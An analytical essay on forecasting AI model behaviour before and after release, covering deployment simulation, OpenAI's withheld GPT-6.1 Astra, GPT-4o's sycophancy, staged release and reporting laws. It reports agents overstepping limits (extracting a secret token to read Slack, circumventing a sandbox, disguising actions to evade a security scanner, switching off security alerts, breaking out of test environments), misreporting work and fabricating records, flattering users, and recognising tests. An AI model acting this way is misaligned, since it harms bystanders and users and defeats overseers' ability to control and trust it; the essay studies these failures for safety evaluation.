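Replayed conversations gave GPT-5.2 little sign that it was being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests. It wrote about grading or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In conventional tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

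In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. In an actual forecast, the new model continues another model's conversation and might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own. The close match is encouraging, but this test was easier than the forecast a developer has to make.

Outside researchers seldom have a company's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Predictions made by replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average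 error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

Agents are much harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change constantly. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff to test whether it could do so realistically.

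A judge model compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these changes, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

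OpenAI used the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the flagged Astra sessions, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra had fewer serious flags overall, but the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

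This simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra's better record was due to recognising the test, but leaving out those tasks can't correct for suspicions that Astra didn't mention.

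### What the forecasts depend on

Deployment simulation counts as pre-deployment evaluation because nobody outside the company has to use the new model. The users in the replayed conversations were answering an older model and cannot react to the new one's replies. But the test depends on those users' real conversations with the older model.

In the function p(v | π, θ), the method uses the new model as the system θ and takes the situations π from the old model's use. Past users, rather than a test designer, therefore determine how often each kind of situation appears.

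The results therefore count against the claim that people can know a system's dispositions only through ongoing interaction with it. OpenAI correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, using replies that no user had seen. The weaker claim that realistic tests depend on someone having used a similar system remains plausible. That system can be several years old and the records of its use public, as with WildChat, though the forecasts are then less accurate. The experiments with agents depended even more on past use, since the simulation became realistic only when it could draw on detailed records of earlier work.

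This dependence becomes a serious limitation when a model can do something new. If the next ChatGPT could make telephone calls, past conversations would not show what people would ask it to do by phone or how it would behave during a call. OpenAI could invent such situations, but it would have to guess how common each one would be. Williams and colleagues warn that good results across the GPT-5 series do not show that the method would work after a sudden change of this kind.

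Long exchanges pose a different problem, because the older model wrote every reply in a replayed conversation except the last. If the new model tends to flatter people a little more each time, the simulation captures one flattering reply but not the effect of earlier ones. The comparison with GPT-5.4's own conversations, which did contain the new model's earlier replies, gives some idea of how much this matters. Using them instead of GPT-5.2's conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments. But the graders judged only the last reply, so these results are weak evidence about harm that builds up over a whole conversation or an agent's work over several days.

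The method is also nearly unable to detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore presents deployment simulation as a supplement to red-teaming and other tests of extreme situations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate rarer risks by oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

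### A model that OpenAI held back

Later in September 2026, OpenAI decided after internal tests not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for how it reported its work to users. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations.

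For this decision, OpenAI needed only good evidence that the model's conduct fell below OpenAI's standard in important respects. It didn't need to know how the model would behave in every situation, or even how often it would deceive ordinary users. Releasing the model would have required much more evidence, because finding a failure is easier than ruling one out. Weaker evidence can also justify a delay because an unnecessary delay usually does less harm than a dangerous release.

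OpenAI had to decide how much overstepping to accept in return for better work, and the tests alone did not settle this. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Its greater persistence may have contributed to both its better work and its overstepping. OpenAI also changed its standard in response to experience. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it strengthened its alignment requirements after a July incident in which models it was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

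Because OpenAI withheld the model, nobody can compare the test results with real use, as the simulation's fifth step does. The public record would look the same if the tests had exaggerated the problem, which can happen when a model misunderstands what a test is for. The decision therefore shows that pre-deployment evaluation can provide enough evidence to act on, but not how accurate that evidence was.

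OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a passage saying that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault, so its decision evidently depended on the degree of the fault. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading with each generation, so he thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. If he is right, the scores support releasing GPT-6.2 Astra less strongly than the same scores supported releasing GPT-6 Astra.

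## Failures found only in use, and the case for staged release

Tests gave OpenAI enough evidence to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Earlier in 2026, though, its tests had missed serious faults in another model, which came to light only when staff began using it. Such failures are the main evidence for the view that testing can never replace use. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some dispositions show themselves only under the conditions of real use.
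2. Developers cannot reproduce all of those conditions in advance.
3. Therefore, people can know some dispositions only through use.

Everyone agrees that developers learn from use. The conclusion that some dispositions can be known only through use is much stronger, because it means that no test before release could have revealed them.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and they found it unusually persistent. When the sandbox blocked it, the model often looked for a way around, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

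In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model, the aim of a public benchmark. Its user had told it to post the result only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish it on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It openly told the user that it was getting around the scanner.

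OpenAI's existing tests missed this behaviour partly because they suited models that work for shorter periods. A ten-minute test cannot show that a model will break a rule after an hour. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so a model might respect a restriction at first and lose track of it later. Its safety controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something the user would never have approved.

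OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, which helped it follow them. It also added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can pause it, leaving the user to decide whether the model should continue. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

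This account omits the number of sessions, the number of failures and the share that the monitor caught, so outsiders can't estimate how much the risk fell. The replays are also imperfect evidence, because the model doesn't always do the same thing twice and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. They mainly tested the safeguards, but the model still took unwanted actions in them, so it evidently kept some of its disposition to overstep. The extra training was meant to weaken that disposition, whereas the monitor masks it.

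The case also supports the first premise less well than it seems to. The model published its result during an internal evaluation, when no customer or employee was relying on it for ordinary work. A long task, two conflicting instructions and a sandbox with a real weakness exposed the fault. A developer can arrange all of these before release, as OpenAI is attempting to do with its new tests.

Infobae describes another of OpenAI's internal cases that better illustrates a failure that depends on real use. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to cover the security alerts that the company's monitoring sent through Slack, and switched them off. The failure required an innocent instruction and one company's particular way of sending alerts. A tester could have built this situation too, but only after thinking of it, and there are countless others like it.

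Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a great deal of computing power to search for failures, and that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. These failures resemble those of the long-running model, so an intensive search can uncover the same general kind of behaviour as use does, though it may miss the circumstances that cause it.

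### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and made it more likely to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release and soon afterwards.

| Source of evidence | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good results, but none of the tests tracked flattery |
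| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No problem that OpenAI mentions |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, choices between two versions and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off, and some disliked its tone and style |
| First two days after full release | Early use, including users' feedback | The behaviour was clearly not what OpenAI wanted |

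OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a weekend, use by the general public had revealed a problem that every earlier check had either missed or shown only weak signs of.

The user trial is a problem for defenders of interaction, because real people talked with the new model and the results were still misleading. OpenAI launched the update because of the trial, overriding its testers' doubts. The trial depended partly on whether people gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and people may well approve of an answer that flatters them. OpenAI had also added the same kind of rating to the signals it used to train the update. If a developer trains a model to earn a certain rating and then judges the model by that rating, neither step will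 reveal a fault in the rating.

The trial also measured the wrong span of time. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A single flattering answer is less likely to harm someone with a bad business plan, or a growing suspicion of their family, than hearing every day that they are right. OpenAI added that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that they generally did. A tester who starts each conversation with an empty memory would miss any such effect.

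The expert testers did better than the trial. Their work was pre-deployment evaluation, because the public did not yet have the model, but they talked with it at length and could follow up anything that seemed odd. In that sense their unease came from interaction, though not from real use. This suggests that interaction was useful in this case mainly because skilled people took part, which they can do before release.

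None of the testers explicitly reported flattery, though OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Their complaints look prescient partly because we know what happened next. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If, for example, one update in ten is bad, and some testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones, their unease raises the probability that an update is bad from 10% to about 18%. That increase would justify spending another week finding out what was bothering them, though not cancelling the update.

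OpenAI drew a similar lesson. It added tests for flattery, promised to let such impressions block a launch even when the numbers look good, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before release.

### Whether the conclusion follows

GPT-4o's flattery became clear in use, but a simple test could have revealed it earlier. A tester could, for example, have described the same foolish plan twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's, and compared the answers. Most known failures also appeared first in use, but not only in use, since a tester can usually reproduce a failure once somebody has described it.

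The argument also has a logical gap. Developers may be unable to reproduce all the conditions of use even though they could reproduce any one of them, just as a visitor to a large library can't read every book before closing time but could read any one of them. The two premises therefore don't establish that there is any particular disposition that tests couldn't detect. They support the weaker conclusion that, whatever tests a developer runs, use will probably reveal some dispositions first. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from the long-running model, saying that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

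A defender of the original conclusion has to identify conditions that don't exist until people have the system, and there are some plausible candidates. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and nobody could have sampled those conversations until people started having them. A user's habits and stored memories also develop over months with a product, and may depend on how much the user trusts it. Deployment simulation can take such material from an earlier model's use, but not from uses the new model will be the first to attract.

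Even here, a developer could imagine a lonely user who asks for advice every night and test how the model responds, but couldn't learn by imagination how many such users there will be. In the function p(v | π, θ), tests can show a lot about the system θ in any situation π that somebody thinks of, while use shows which situations occur and how often. This information about use concerns people more than the model, but a developer still needs it to forecast how often the model will cause harm, and sometimes to learn that a model is better than its tests suggested, as with the agents that heeded warnings more often in real work than in a matched test.

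### What it costs to learn from use

By the time a developer learns of a failure from use, someone has usually suffered from it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them probably received bad advice at a difficult time. But the developer can control how many people are exposed. Testing can also cause harm. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. Those companies were not customers and had not agreed to take part in the tests. The risk depends on what a model can access and who is monitoring it, so a carefully supervised pilot may be safer than a poorly isolated test.

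Some failures also cannot be undone. When the long-running model published its training method, OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another company. Nobody was hurt, but withdrawal would not have helped either if the model had published patients' medical records. A developer can limit early use to actions that it can reverse, for example by letting an agent edit a copy of a database and having a person approve the final version. But this provides little evidence about what the agent would do with the real database. If a single failure would be catastrophic, waiting for it to happen is unacceptable, and good behaviour when the stakes are low may be no evidence of how the agent would behave when they are high.

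Developers also use what they learn about a model to change it, and changes to a model can quickly make knowledge of it out of date. After OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, it trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, so staff had seen the failures of an earlier version. The GPT-4o update, for example, combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users.

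But the same is true when a developer retrains a model after a failed test. In both cases the measured rates no longer apply, but the developer still knows where to look. Developers can turn a failure found in use into a test for every later version. OpenAI reports that when its models improved on tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use, but it gives no figures. A model may also learn to pass the new tests without improving much elsewhere, as happened when Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas like those in its blackmail tests.

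Developers may also overlook failures that happen in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). For example, models can do more without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the models tested before it could only do this with problems that would take at most 6 minutes. Developers can still examine what an agent does, but a record of actions often doesn't show why the agent took them, and the long-running model's failures were hard to recognise from single actions.

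### Widening access in steps

Staged release is the usual practical answer to these difficulties. The developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access only if the results are acceptable, keeping the option to withdraw the model at any point. Each stage can reveal something the previous one could not.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
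| Tests before anyone uses the model | Capabilities, known kinds of failure, conduct in dangerous situations | Situations nobody thought of |
| Limited use by the developer's staff | Failures in long and complicated real work | Behaviour with people unlike the staff |
| Volunteers or a small share of customers | Behaviour with more varied people and requests | Very rare failures, slow harm, faults that users like |
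| General release with monitoring | Rare failures, and new ways of using the model | Failures nobody notices, situations that have not yet arisen |

The benefit of staged release is easiest to see with a rare failure. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in 50,000, and a company's staff have 10,000 conversations with it. The staff have only about an 18% chance of encountering the failure. The company then gives the model to 1% of its customers, who together have 100,000 conversations a day. In a week, about 14 of these conversations will go badly wrong, and the company is almost certain to have at least one case to learn from. If it had released the model to everyone at once, about 1,400 conversations would have gone badly wrong in the same week.

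Staged release also makes failures easier to explain. Moving directly from a test suite to the public changes the users, tasks, conversation length and software at once. If a company moves from staff to volunteers and changes nothing else, a sudden rise in complaints is probably related to the volunteers or what they ask for.

The 14 cases are useful only if someone recognises them. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in something like stages, with tests, expert testers and a small trial before the full release. The trial gave false reassurance because it measured whether people liked the answers. A company therefore has to decide what to look for at each stage, and it should not use a measure that it also used to train the model. It would help to ask some people in the trial what they did as a result of the advice, or to have someone with no stake in the conversations read a sample of them.

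The length of a stage matters as well. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to all its users over two days and took about two more to see that something was wrong. If it had added a tenth of users each day from Thursday, about 40% would have had the update by Sunday. The warning might have come a little later, since fewer people would have been using the update, but most users would probably have been spared. Few companies will hold a model back for months, so harm that develops that slowly needs a different approach. Companies can follow a group of early users after the general release and compare them with people who started later.

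Staged release also requires that the developer be able to return to the previous model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because the model ran on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to finish the earlier stages of release before publishing them. Even a company that keeps the weights may hesitate to withdraw a new model once customers depend on it, which is a reason to decide beforehand which results would lead to a withdrawal.

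Staged release works best for faults that appear at a fairly constant rate and do limited damage each time. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until it has wide access, because every early stage would go smoothly and developers would treat each success as a reason to widen access further.

### Legal duties after release

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to keep learning about their systems after release, though many of the rules have little effect so far. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* reproduces a definition under which providers must collect and review "experience gained from the use" of their systems, so that they can immediately make any necessary corrections.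 The Act also requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. The aims include detecting risks early and ensuring accountability, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

Both duties formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a few days earlier, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and toys. Until then, the monitoring duties probably apply to few systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that providers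 will still need a monitoring system and a plan, but the Commission no longer has to impose a template for the plan and will publish guidance with a voluntary one by September 2027. The amendments also give companies more room to test high-risk products in real-world conditions before sale, which amounts to an early stage of release under legal supervision.

Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This exemption makes sense if a system's design determines its risks, but less so if people start using an unchanged system for something new, as they did when they turned to ChatGPT for personal advice.

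The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that providers of the largest models still have duties on reporting and systemic risk, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* include evaluating the riskiest models, monitoring them once they are on the market and reporting serious incidents, so testing and observation in use are parts of the same analysis under the code.

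California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent (La Nación, *Respaldada por Anthropic*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But Jefferson Public Radio describes California's reporting threshold as high, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. The state published its recommendations in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They include continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026), but they are not yet law.

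The long-running model's unwanted actions would probably not have met California's current reporting threshold, so the public learned of them only because OpenAI chose to publish them. A wider duty to report would reveal more such failures, but it would not by itself show how common they are. A regulator who receives 20 reports about one model and 5 about another can't tell which is more dangerous without knowing how much people use each model and how carefully each company looks for failures.
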